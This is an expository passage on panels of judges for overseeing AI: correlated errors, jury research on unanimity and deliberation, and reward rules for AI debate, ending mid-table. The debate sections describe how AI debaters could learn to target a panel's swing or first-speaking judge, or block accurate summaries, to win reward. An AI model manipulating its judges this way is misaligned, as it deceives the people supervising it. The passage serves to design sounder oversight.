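The correlation ρ between two judges' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the earlier example with the misleading table, ρ is about 0.19, although no judge influenced another.

Let σ² be the variance of a single judge's errors, recorded as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The average error of n judges has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the average error of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

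m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* discusses the same formula for human experts. With seven judges and a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the panel is equivalent to 7/2.8 = 2.5 independent votes. As more judges join, this equivalent approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with this correlation can exceed about 3.3 independent votes.

Shared errors also change how likely the majority is to be right after a given split. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) model each case as having its own probability that a judge will get it right. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with mean p and vary more from case to case when ρ is higher. For seven judges with p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, the majority is right 63% of the time, compared with 71% if the judges' errors were independent. After a 4–3 split, the majority is only 53% likely to be right. Unanimous votes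 rise from 3% to about 25% of cases, but the probability that a unanimous vote is right falls from 94% to 75%.

### Panels of AI judges

Researchers measured the correlations between AI judges' errors several times in 2026. The results are not evidence about people, because AI judges often learn from similar data by similar methods. A human panel's errors may be more or less correlated.

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave similar tasks to 32 models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two chatbot responses, and compared small open-weight models with leading commercial ones.

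| Source | Panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models | 2.0–2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, each with two prompts | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different companies | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models and 5 small ones | 3.8 |

Kohli's results show most clearly how these shared errors reduce accuracy. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time instead of the expected 0.02%. The panel barely matched its best member on one set of questions, and on another it was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best judge. A designer would need questions with known answers to identify the best judge.

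More capable judges were not more independent. The three leading models in the study by Hossain and colleagues were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Their majority still did better on that test than the mixed panel of eleven (93.3% against 91.5%), even though it had less than half as many effective votes. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). The effective number of votes measures how much the judges duplicate each other, and a designer cannot choose a panel from it alone.

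It can also miss the most important errors. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. The figure also depends on what the researcher is trying to recover. Li and colleagues compared their panels' vote shares with the shares of people who chose each answer, and by that measure the same 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 votes.

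Asking one AI judge several times adds even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same model. For one small model, taking the majority of five verdicts instead of one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) combined three different models and gained only 0.06% once the individual judges were right about 89% of the time.

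Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. But he simulated these panels by drawing labels from the pooled answers, as if annotators were interchangeable. He also used the same annotators' majority answer as the right answer, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct. To measure ρ for human judges, a developer needs cases whose answers come from another source, such as summaries with planted mistakes.

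### Requiring more than a bare majority

The regulator who has to decide about the chemical plant may think it much worse to approve an inaccurate summary than to reject an accurate one. She could require five, six or seven approvals instead of four. If the judges are independent and each right 60% of the time, these thresholds have the following effects:

| Approvals required | Accurate summaries rejected | Inaccurate summaries approved |
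|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 29% |
| 5 | 58% | 10% |
| 6 | 84% | 2% |
| 7 | 97% | 0.2% |

A higher threshold reduces false approvals but increases false rejections, whereas better judges reduce both. If each judge were right 90% of the time, requiring five approvals would reject under 3% of accurate summaries and approve about 0.02% of inaccurate ones.

List argues that the threshold should be a fixed margin rather than a fixed proportion. If the regulator starts from even odds and wants to be 99% sure, she needs a margin of 12 votes, such as 12–0 or 56–44, when each judge is right 60% of the time. She needs a margin of only 5 when each judge is right 75% of the time. A two-thirds rule works badly with judges who are right 60% of the time. In a very large panel, about 60% of them will vote for the right answer, so an accurate summary will almost never get two thirds of the votes.

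This argument depends on the judges being independent and equally good at recognising both answers. If their errors are correlated, a 56–44 vote may be very weak evidence, and a designer has more reason to consider the proportion as well. List also accepts that a proportion rule can serve other purposes, such as protecting a minority. That matters when judges disagree about values, because the threshold then determines whose objections can block a decision.

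*Inquiry and deliberation in judicial systems* (2016) advises against requiring more than a bare majority of jurors, based on computer simulations that also showed little benefit in having more than 12 to 15 jurors. The regulator's best threshold, however, depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, she should approve only when the summary is at least 90% likely to be accurate. With seven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, and even odds before the vote that the summary is accurate, only a 7–0 vote meets that standard.

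### When unanimity is a warning sign

Requiring unanimity can change how judges vote, and even without that requirement, a unanimous verdict may be weaker evidence than it looks. Under Talmudic law, the Sanhedrin, which tried capital cases, acquitted the accused if every judge voted to convict. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, explains this rule as a defence against a powerful person who controls the whole court. Such a court would always convict unanimously, so a single vote to acquit would show that the judges were free to disagree.

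In Dewan's model, the whole panel is compromised with probability λ and then votes one way whatever the truth is. Otherwise the judges vote independently. A unanimous vote multiplies the odds of that verdict by

((1 − λ)pⁿ + λ)/((1 − λ)(1 − p)ⁿ + λ).

A vote with one dissenter can only come from a free panel, so it multiplies the odds by (p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻², as before.

The model also applies if all seven judges checked the summary with the same AI assistant, and the assistant reports "no errors" for everything when it fails. With judges who are 60% accurate, a 7–0 vote becomes weaker evidence than a 6–1 vote once the chance of such a failure exceeds about 0.24%. If that chance is 5%, the summary is only 60% likely to be accurate after a 7–0 vote, the same as after a 4–3 vote from independent judges. The threshold is so low because seven independent judges who are 60% accurate would seldom all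 agree. Judges who are 90% accurate agree much more often, so even with a 1% chance of failure, their 7–0 verdict is 98% likely to be right.

This reversal happens only when a failure affects every judge at once, regardless of the truth. If errors are only partly shared, as in the model used by Yang and colleagues, unanimity loses much of its value but is still stronger evidence than any split. Kohli's AI judges are closer to this second case. On his first set of questions, they were right 90.9% of the time when unanimous and 63.1% when at least one disagreed. A designer therefore has good reason to check some unanimous verdicts, but has reason to trust them less than divided ones only if something could have swayed the whole panel.

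Judges can also produce unanimity by following each other. In *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, List and Pettit (2003) describe judges who tell each other their private opinions and then vote. Each knows that the majority is more likely to be right than they are alone, so the minority switches sides. A private 4–3 split becomes a recorded 7–0 vote, but the verdict is no more likely to be right. To know how strong a unanimous vote is as evidence, the designer needs a record of what each judge thought before hearing from the others.

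## What jury research shows about deliberation and decision rules

A panel that has recorded its private opinions can still discuss the case before it decides. Juries also deliberate before reaching a verdict, and lawyers have long disagreed about how many jurors should have to agree. In *Johnson v. Louisiana* (1972), the US Supreme Court let states convict people on a divided vote. The justices in the majority expected jurors to hear out a juror who disagreed, even when they could outvote him. The dissenting justices predicted that jurors would stop deliberating once they had enough votes. *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) describes the experiments that followed and adds a study of real juries. The designer of a seven-judge panel must also choose how many judges have to agree, and whether to tell them that number.

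### How often the first majority wins

Researchers rarely get to watch real juries. After a Chicago research project taped several deliberations in 1955, strong protests led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room (Devine and colleagues, *Jury Decision Making*, 2001). Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who worked on the same project, had to rely on what former jurors told them about the first ballot. In *The American Jury* (1966), they reported that the minority on that ballot overturned the majority in only about one criminal case in ten. They compared deliberation to developing a photograph whose image is already on the negative.

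Diamond and colleagues object that juries often discuss a case at length before they vote, so comparing first ballots with verdicts misses jurors who changed their minds before the first ballot. Experiments with mock juries avoid this problem because researchers can ask for each juror's opinion before the discussion starts. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington did so in *Inside the Jury* (1983). Their 69 mock juries chose among four possible verdicts in a criminal trial, and 13 of them (19%) did not return the verdict that the initial majority had preferred, including four that reached no verdict.

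These averages include juries that were nearly unanimous from the start, so they are weak evidence about a panel that begins 4–3. Later mock-jury studies suggest that an initial majority for guilt reliably produces a conviction only when it includes at least three quarters of the jurors, whereas an acquittal is likely if half of them favour it. Jurors are told to acquit if they have reasonable doubt, which gives those who favour acquittal an advantage in the argument.

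### When jurors can outvote a dissenter

Hastie and his colleagues showed mock juries the same trial but required all twelve jurors, ten, or eight to agree on a verdict. Juries that didn't need unanimity finished sooner. They were more likely to vote within the first ten minutes, and then voted repeatedly until they had a verdict. Juries that needed unanimity tended to vote later and discussed the evidence more thoroughly. Under the weaker rules, more jurors had said very little by the end because the discussions were shorter, though jurors did not speak significantly less often.

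Diamond and colleagues could check whether real jurors behave this way because the Arizona Supreme Court let them film 50 civil trials and the juries' deliberations. An Arizona civil jury has eight members, and any six can return a verdict. Of the 50 juries, 33 were unanimous, 16 outvoted at least one member on at least one claim, and one reached no verdict. In 37 cases, a juror mentioned before the verdict that they didn't all have to agree. This happened within the first ten minutes in six of the 16 divided juries, but only six of the 33 unanimous ones.

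Most of the juries argued seriously about the evidence, and some kept trying to persuade a dissenter whose vote they didn't need. One jury applauded when the last holdout joined them. Others stopped arguing once they had the six votes required for a verdict. A foreperson told one holdout, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you." Another jury disagreed about whether a property owner was liable for a condition he knew about but did not consider dangerous. The holdout had understood the judge's instruction correctly and the majority had not, but the majority stopped discussing it once they had enough votes. In a third case, the trial judge would have sided with the holdout, but other jurors were signing the verdict form while she explained her medical evidence. Two of them began to agree with her, and another replied that they were already signing.

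The holdouts resembled the other jurors in age, education and experience, and none defended a position by misremembering the evidence. Trial judges recorded how they would have decided each case. They agreed with the jury in eight of the divided cases and with the holdouts in six, but they agreed with about 80% of the unanimous verdicts. A judge's opinion doesn't prove which verdict was right, but we would expect this pattern if a divided verdict is weaker evidence than a unanimous one.

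Jurors also rated deliberation lower when the jury was divided. Members of unanimous juries rated their fellow jurors' open-mindedness at 6.0 out of 7. On divided juries, the winning side gave a rating of 5.1 and the holdouts 4.4. Since every jury had the same six-vote rule, the divided ones may have had harder cases, although their members did not rate the cases as closer or the evidence as more difficult. The study covers only 22% of the eligible trials because many lawyers and litigants refused to take part. Hastie and his colleagues found the same difference in ratings in an experiment that assigned the rules at random.

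### The Scottish experiment

Scotland has traditionally used juries of 15 that decide by a simple majority, so eight votes are enough. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* (2019) tested this arrangement with 64 mock juries. The 863 participants watched an hour-long film of a rape or assault trial and then deliberated for up to 90 minutes. Half the juries needed only a simple majority, and the other half needed what the study calls unanimity, which the Scottish Government defined to include votes of ten out of 12 or 13 out of 15.

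| | Simple majority | Near-unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of discussion | 37 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Juries that were frequently heated | 4 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Jurors who felt fully involved | 86% | 92% |
| Jurors' rating of their own influence (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Jurors confident in the verdict | 76% | 87% |

The confidence figures leave out hung juries, which were possible only under the stricter rule, so the figures make that rule look somewhat better than it was.

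The Scottish researchers found that the extra 17 minutes made no significant difference to the number of issues juries discussed or to how accurately they discussed the law. In 14 of the 64 juries, somebody wrongly said that the accused had to prove his innocence, and another juror objected in only eight of those. The stricter rule did not make such mistakes rarer or objections more common.

This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that unanimity makes juries more thorough, because the Scottish study didn't test a rule that required every vote. Jurors in both halves of the study could outvote a lone dissenter. Near-unanimity on a jury of 12 meant ten votes, which was one of the weaker rules in the American experiment.

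The rules made no statistically significant difference to the verdicts, but with 64 juries only a large difference would have been detectable. Individual jurors were more likely to favour conviction after deliberating under a simple-majority rule. In 51 of the 64 juries, most jurors had initially wanted to acquit, so the stricter rule may just have led more of the minority to join the majority. But the minority did not always give way. Among the juries that needed near-unanimity, five of the six that started with a majority for guilt failed to reach a verdict, compared with one of the 25 that started with a majority for acquittal. A panel might behave similarly if the regulator tells its judges to approve a summary only when they are sure. Three judges with doubts would then be harder to persuade than three who wanted to approve.

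The Scottish study also compared jury sizes. Observers regularly saw people try and fail to speak on 13 of the 32 juries with 15 members, compared with two of the 32 juries with 12 members. This is a reason to keep a panel small if its members will deliberate.

Mock jurors know that their verdict won't send anyone to prison. Lorimer, in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform*, reports that the legal charity JUSTICE Scotland opposed using this study as a basis for changing the jury system. But filmed trials give every jury the same evidence, which no study of real trials can do.

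### How unanimity could convict the innocent

The studies so far assume that a juror's vote shows what the juror believes. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) instead considers jurors who vote for whatever will produce the best verdict. In their model, requiring unanimity can lead to high rates of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, even though the rule is meant to reduce the first error while accepting more of the second.

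Suppose seven jurors each have private evidence that is right 60% of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start. The defendant is convicted only if all seven vote guilty, and otherwise goes free. One juror's evidence points to innocence. Her vote matters only if the other six all vote guilty, so she should decide as if they will. If the others vote according to their own evidence, six pieces of evidence then point to guilt and one points to innocence, which makes the defendant 88% likely to be guilty. A juror who is willing to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not should therefore vote guilty, against her own evidence.

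The other jurors can reason the same way. But if they all voted guilty whatever their evidence, their votes would tell her nothing, and she would do better to rely on her own. The stable outcome is in between. Let s be the probability that a juror whose evidence points to innocence votes guilty anyway. A juror then votes guilty with probability 0.6 + 0.4s if the defendant is guilty and 0.4 + 0.6s if he is innocent. Nobody gains by changing strategy when six guilty votes are exactly as strong as one juror's own evidence:

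((0.6 + 0.4s)/(0.4 + 0.6s))⁶ = 0.6/0.4.

This gives s ≈ 0.71. So seven in ten of the jurors who have evidence of innocence vote guilty, with these results:

| Rule and jury | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, 7 jurors | 29% | 29% |
| Unanimity, 7 honest jurors | 0.2% | 97% |
| Unanimity, 7 strategic jurors | 26% | 58% |
| Majority, 25 jurors | 15% | 15% |
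| Unanimity, 25 strategic jurors | 29% | 56% |

With seven jurors, strategic voting removes nearly all the protection that unanimity gives to the innocent. With 25 jurors, unanimity leads to about twice as many wrongful convictions as a majority vote. Adding jurors improves majority verdicts because it adds information, but under unanimity it also gives each juror more reason to ignore her own evidence.

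The figures depend heavily on how sure the jurors want to be before they convict. If they would convict only when guilt is at least 90% likely, 88% is not enough, and each of the seven should vote honestly. Twelve jurors with the same standard would have some reason to vote strategically, because eleven honest votes for guilt and one against would make guilt 98% likely, but they would still convict fewer than one in 1,000 innocent defendants. The danger is therefore greatest when jurors will convict on a modest probability of guilt.

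### Mistrials, discussion and a laboratory test

The model also assumes that one dissenting vote produces an acquittal. In many courts it produces a mistrial, after which the prosecution can try again. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), the economist Peter Coughlan added mistrials to the model and, separately, let jurors communicate before they vote. In each case, he found general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, meaning no juror can do better by voting differently while the others vote honestly. When jurors vote honestly in these models, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

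The possibility of a mistrial gives a juror good reason to dissent. Suppose six of the same seven jurors vote guilty and the seventh has evidence of innocence. If she joins them, the verdict is wrong 12% of the time. If she votes honestly, the result is a mistrial and a new jury hears the case. If juries go on voting honestly until one is unanimous, the final verdict is wrong only about 6% of the time. However, seven such jurors agree without discussion only 3% of the time, so the court would need about 34 juries on average.

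If jurors want the same thing, they can tell each other what their evidence shows, add it up and all vote for the verdict it supports. The voting rule then hardly matters. But jurors who differ in how much proof they require may not be candid. Someone who would convict when 70% sure of guilt might keep quiet about a doubt if she knows that one more cautious juror can block a conviction. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

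Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory. They put subjects in groups of three or six and gave each subject a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Groups decided by majority or by unanimity, in some sessions after a non-binding straw poll. For groups that needed unanimity and had no poll, the theory predicts that subjects with a clue pointing to "innocent" will vote "guilty" 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The actual rates were 36% and 48%.

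Many people did vote against their own evidence, and more did so in the larger groups, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. But the rate in the larger groups was well below the prediction, and that difference has a large effect when all six members must vote to convict. At the observed rate, a group of six would convict an innocent defendant less than one time in ten, while the theory predicts nearly one in five. It would also do so less often than a group of three, while the theory predicts more often. When there was a straw poll, most subjects reported their clues honestly. They had no reason to distrust each other, since they all earned money for the same correct decision.

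### Whether discussion makes a group more accurate

People in a straw poll share only their votes, but in a discussion they also exchange reasons, which can correct mistakes or spread them. Hedden argues in *Should Juries Deliberate?* that instead of deliberating, juries should vote, average their estimates of the probability of guilt, or exchange opinions in a more structured way.

His theoretical objection is that jurors who influence each other no longer err independently, so Condorcet's theorem does not apply to them. He concedes that discussion might still make each juror more competent, but he doubts that it helps much. In one mock-jury experiment he cites, deliberation improved jurors' memory of the trial only slightly and made them more confident whether or not they were right.

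Discussion can also make people hide what they think. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analysed a survey of about 3,500 jurors in four large urban courts, all of which required unanimity. According to Hedden, 38% of the juries had at least one member who voted for the overall verdict but privately disagreed with it. Some may have given in to pressure, and others may just have wanted to go home.

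Jurors may also follow each other for good reasons and still go wrong. Hedden describes an experiment in which subjects guessed which of two urns the researchers were using. One held two red balls and one white, and the other held two white and one red. Each subject in turn privately saw one ball, which then went back into the urn, and announced a guess to the group. If the first two people guess "mostly red", a third who sees a white ball should still say "mostly red", because two draws outweigh one. Everyone after that should say the same. If seven people play this way, and go by their own ball when undecided, the first two will agree 56% of the time and the rest will then follow them. Those unanimous guesses will be right only 80% of the time. Seven independent guesses that all agreed would be right more than 99% of the time.

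Hedden notes that jurors are less exposed to this than the subjects were, because they all hear the same trial and differ mainly in what they remember. Seven judges who have each read different parts of a 400-page report have much more private information than jurors do. They therefore gain more from talking, but they also lose more if the fourth judge doesn't mention what they read on page 212 because the first three approved the summary.

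Groups can also become more extreme than their members. In experiments by David Schkade and his colleagues, which Hedden cites, mock jurors decided how much a defendant should pay in punitive damages, first alone and then together. In 27% of the juries that awarded damages, the award matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had proposed beforehand. The awards also varied more from jury to jury than the averages of the members' individual proposals did.

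The strongest evidence in favour of discussion comes from outside the courtroom. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a live crowd of 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants answered alone, then formed small groups and agreed on answers to some of the questions. The average of as few as four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Each group had its own discussion, so a mistake in one did not spread to the rest.

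These results are easier to reconcile if we consider what each group was asked. The height of a tower has a right answer, and a person who knows something relevant can often explain it to the others. The online workers in the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues also became more accurate after they discussed cases with known answers. Jurors setting punitive damages have no right answer to find and no upper limit, so if they agree that a company behaved badly, they can keep pushing the figure up. Judging the summary's accuracy is more like estimating the tower's height, at least when a dissenter can point to a page. But if the judges disagree about how serious an omission is, their discussion may be more like the jurors' discussion of damages.

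We cannot tell from jury research whether Hedden or his opponents are right. As he points out, the mock-jury studies that support unanimity compare deliberating juries only with each other, not with juries that vote without deliberating.

### Changes in the law

American law has moved towards unanimity. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a state jury must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime, ending the nonunanimous convictions it had allowed in 1972. The justices argued mainly about whether to overrule that precedent. Salwin Law's *Supreme Court Requires Unanimous Jury Verdicts* quotes Justice Kavanaugh's remark that none of them defended the earlier result. Povilonis (2026), in *Nonunanimous Acquittals*, points out that the Constitution requires unanimity for convictions, but not every state requires it for acquittals.

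The ruling did not cover every jury decision. Alabama still allows a divided jury to impose a death sentence, and Friedman, in *Restoring Unanimity*, reports that divided juries sentenced 80% of the people on its death row. Friedman traces the rule to the state's reaction to growing Black political participation in the 1960s and 1970s. A rule that lets a majority ignore a few votes can silence a particular group, which also matters when the members of an oversight panel differ in their values.

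In 2025 the Scottish Parliament raised the number of votes needed for a conviction from eight out of 15 to ten. It also abolished "not proven", a second acquittal verdict that juries could choose instead of "not guilty". The mock-jury study had found that jurors were less likely to favour a guilty verdict when "not proven" was available, so abolishing it alone might have led to more convictions. The higher threshold makes convictions harder to reach.

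### From juries to oversight panels

Some jurors stop listening once they know they have enough votes, and this is the most useful finding for a panel's designer. A designer could keep the required majority secret, or have the seven judges go through the evidence before anyone counts votes. If the panel still divides 4–3, the designer could ask the majority to answer each of the dissenters' points before the verdict becomes final. The jury studies did not test these measures, but a developer could test them more easily than a court could.

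Courts almost never learn the right answer. Diamond and colleagues could not say whether the holdouts or the majority were right in the six cases where the judge sided with the holdouts. Jury researchers must therefore rely on indirect measures, such as the length of the discussion and the jurors' confidence. The Scottish jurors became more confident without covering more of the evidence. An AI developer can instead plant errors in summaries, record the judges' verdicts before and after they talk, and measure directly whether the discussion helped.

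An extra 17 minutes adds little work for a jury, which decides only one case, but it would add almost 200,000 hours for seven judges who each review 100,000 training cases. Strategic voting also depends on how the developer or regulator uses the verdicts. A judge has a reason to vote against her own evidence if the regulator will act only on a unanimous verdict, but much less reason if the developer stores each judge's verdict as a separate label.

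The jury studies are least informative about the advocates. Lawyers learn from experience what tends to persuade jurors, but an AI debater might train on thousands of verdicts from the same panel. If the judges on a seven-person panel usually follow whoever speaks first, the debater could learn to aim its arguments at that person, and the panel would then be little harder to mislead than a single judge.

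## Debates judged by a panel

AI debaters trained on a panel's verdicts learn to do whatever earns reward. If seven judges read a debate about the summary, the developer needs a rule for turning their seven votes into a reward for each debater. That rule affects which judges the debaters try to persuade.

### What each debater earns

Suppose the panel votes 4–3 that the summary is accurate. Under majority rule, the debater who defended the summary earns 1 and the critic earns 0. If each debater earns its share of the votes, the defender earns 4/7 and the critic earns 3/7. A developer worried about false approvals could instead require the defender to win all seven votes, in which case the defender earns 0 and the critic earns 1.

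Suppose the defender can make one more statement before the vote. Three judges are certain to support the defender. A fourth has a 60% chance of doing so, two doubtful judges have a 30% chance each, and the last has a 5% chance. If they vote independently, the most likely result is 4–3 in favour. The defender could use the statement to reassure the fourth judge (raising 60% to 90%), appeal to the two doubtful judges (30% to 50% each), or answer the last judge's objection (5% to 25%).

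| Defender's last statement | Chance of a majority | Expected share of votes | Chance of all seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 61% | 0.3% |
| For the fourth judge | 95% | 65% | 0.4% |
| For the two doubtful judges | 91% | 66% | 0.8% |
| For the last judge | 85% | 64% | 1.4% |

The defender's best statement depends on the voting rule. Under majority rule, a judge's vote matters only if the other six split 3–3, so the defender gains most by persuading the judge in the middle. Under the share rule, each vote counts for 1/7, so the defender should choose the statement that wins the most votes in total. If the defender needs all seven votes, the value of persuading one judge equals the probability of winning the other six, so it has to focus on persuading the judge who is hardest to convince.

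This last rule makes the critic's task much easier, because the critic has to persuade only one judge and can look for the most persuadable. The rule protects the regulator against false approvals but lets a dishonest critic block a good summary. The developer could avoid rewarding the critic for a split by giving neither debater a reward, but then the game is no longer zero-sum. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that debaters in such games have a reason to cooperate, which may reduce accuracy.

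Rewarding debaters by their share of the votes has a different weakness. A dishonest debater who confuses the same three judges every time loses every debate 4–3 but still receives 43% of the available reward. Majority rule would give that debater nothing, but it also gives no reward for an improvement from one vote to three, so it is a coarser training signal.

A developer can also reward debaters for the judges' confidence in their answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the final probability that a single judge gave to that debater's answer. If a panel's designer averaged this score over seven judges, the least convinced judges would affect the average most, because raising a judge from 5% to 10% adds as much as raising one from 50% to 100%. The score isn't zero-sum. If four judges are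 80% sure that the summary is accurate and three are 80% sure that it isn't, the defender averages about −1.18 and the critic −1.46. Both debaters would score higher, at −1, if they left all seven judges at 50%.

A designer can compare such rules with a measure from *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), the difference between a debater's score when it argues for the true answer and its score when it argues for the false one. If seven independent judges each side with the truth 60% of the time, majority rule gives an honest debater an average score of 0.71 and a dishonest one 0.29, a difference of 0.42. The difference is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 under the share rule and only about 0.03 under a rule that requires all seven votes. But if each judge sides with the truth only 40% of the time, all three differences become negative, and majority rule rewards lying most. A developer who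 is unsure whether the judges are better than chance therefore has a reason to prefer the share rule.

To address the middle judge, debaters also need to know who that is. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, both debaters could see the judge's current probabilities after every round. If they could see the same for each of seven judges, they would know whom to address, so a designer may want to hide these numbers or show only their average.

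### Judges of different skill and belief

Michael and colleagues used one judge per debate, but their results show how much judges can differ. People debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read, and could show the judge short quotations from them. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of consultancies, where a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them, and each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this is luck, since a judge who is right 84% of the time would judge 18 out of 18 debates correctly about once in 23 attempts.

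The causes of the mistakes suggest how much a panel could have helped. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, which another judge might have noticed. But in 46%, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, so seven judges reading the same exchange would all have lacked it. (A mistake could have more than one cause.) *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports a similar problem. Its human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, and most of the debate errors came from poor work by the debater with the correct answer, usually a bad choice of quotations.

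In the 2023 debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge decided when to stop, and a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after a single round. They suggest requiring at least one more round after the first, or after the judge changes sides. With seven judges, the designer also has to choose who may end the debate. If any four can stop it, they may do so before the other three have had their questions answered.

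Judges can also start with opposite beliefs. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged factual claims about the disease, some after a debate between two AI systems and some after a consultancy with one.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
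|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges about seven points more accurate. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless stress that it helped mainstream judges most, because its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for them and 4.7 for sceptics (a difference that could be chance). The gap arises because mainstream judges became less accurate after consultancy. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% still had the right answer at the end.

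Two groups with opposed beliefs were about equally accurate after the debates, which is the more useful result for a panel. This result gives a designer no reason to weight one group's votes more heavily. Whether mixing the groups improves the majority verdict depends on how often they are wrong about the same claims.

### An experiment with 507 people

Carro and colleagues tested several ways of using more than one judge. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds. The judges were 507 people without special knowledge of the subjects, and roughly half began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, a judge who thought that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft might have to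 decide what US policy on supersonic passenger flights had been in the 1970s.

| Protocol | Sample | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Three votes weighted by confidence | The same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
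| Discussion with two AI judges | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028 for each). Consultancy did not help. The 80 people who questioned a single AI consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Carro and colleagues formed the 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate in one of the other conditions (the single-judge debates and the two kinds of discussion). They used the answers these people had given before any discussion as votes, so no group actually voted together. When three people choose between two statements, a simple majority vote cannot tie, but a vote weighted by confidence can, only if one person's confidence equals the sum of the other two's. When weighted votes tied in panels of AI judges, the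 researchers used the simple majority.

Weighted voting had the highest accuracy, but it was right in only two more of the 72 groups than the simple majority (47 versus 45), which is little evidence that it is the better rule. Carro and colleagues also didn't test whether voting beat a single judge. Among the human protocols, they directly compared only the single-judge debates with a variant that asked about a related claim afterwards, and found no significant difference. The 4.9-point gap between single judges and majority votes has a standard error of nearly eight points, even before accounting for the overlap in people between the two samples.

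The improvement from voting also looks larger because the groups started from low accuracy. People in the discussion condition, answering alone after the debate, were right 63.0% of the time, slightly more often than the majority votes were. A small benefit from voting is still plausible. About 59% of people across the three conditions that supplied the groups were right after the debate. Under Condorcet's formula, a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the groups achieved.

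Discussion did not measurably improve the judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four judges talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Afterwards, seven people had switched from the right answer to the wrong one and six had switched from wrong to right, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The judges had all read the same debate and knew little about the subject, so they had few facts to offer each other.

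The judges' prior beliefs affected accuracy much more than the voting rule did. Debate raised the share of correct simple-majority verdicts from 66.7% to 83.3% in groups where most members had started with the true general belief, and from 19.4% to 41.7% in groups where most had started with the false one. After debate, groups with two misinformed members out of three were therefore still right less often than they would have been by chance.

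### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges, and instructed each to hold either the true or the false general belief. This let them set up panels that began split 2–1 or 4–3. In most panels, all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. For the diverse panels, they drew the judges at random from five models and gave them different demographic profiles.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
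|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
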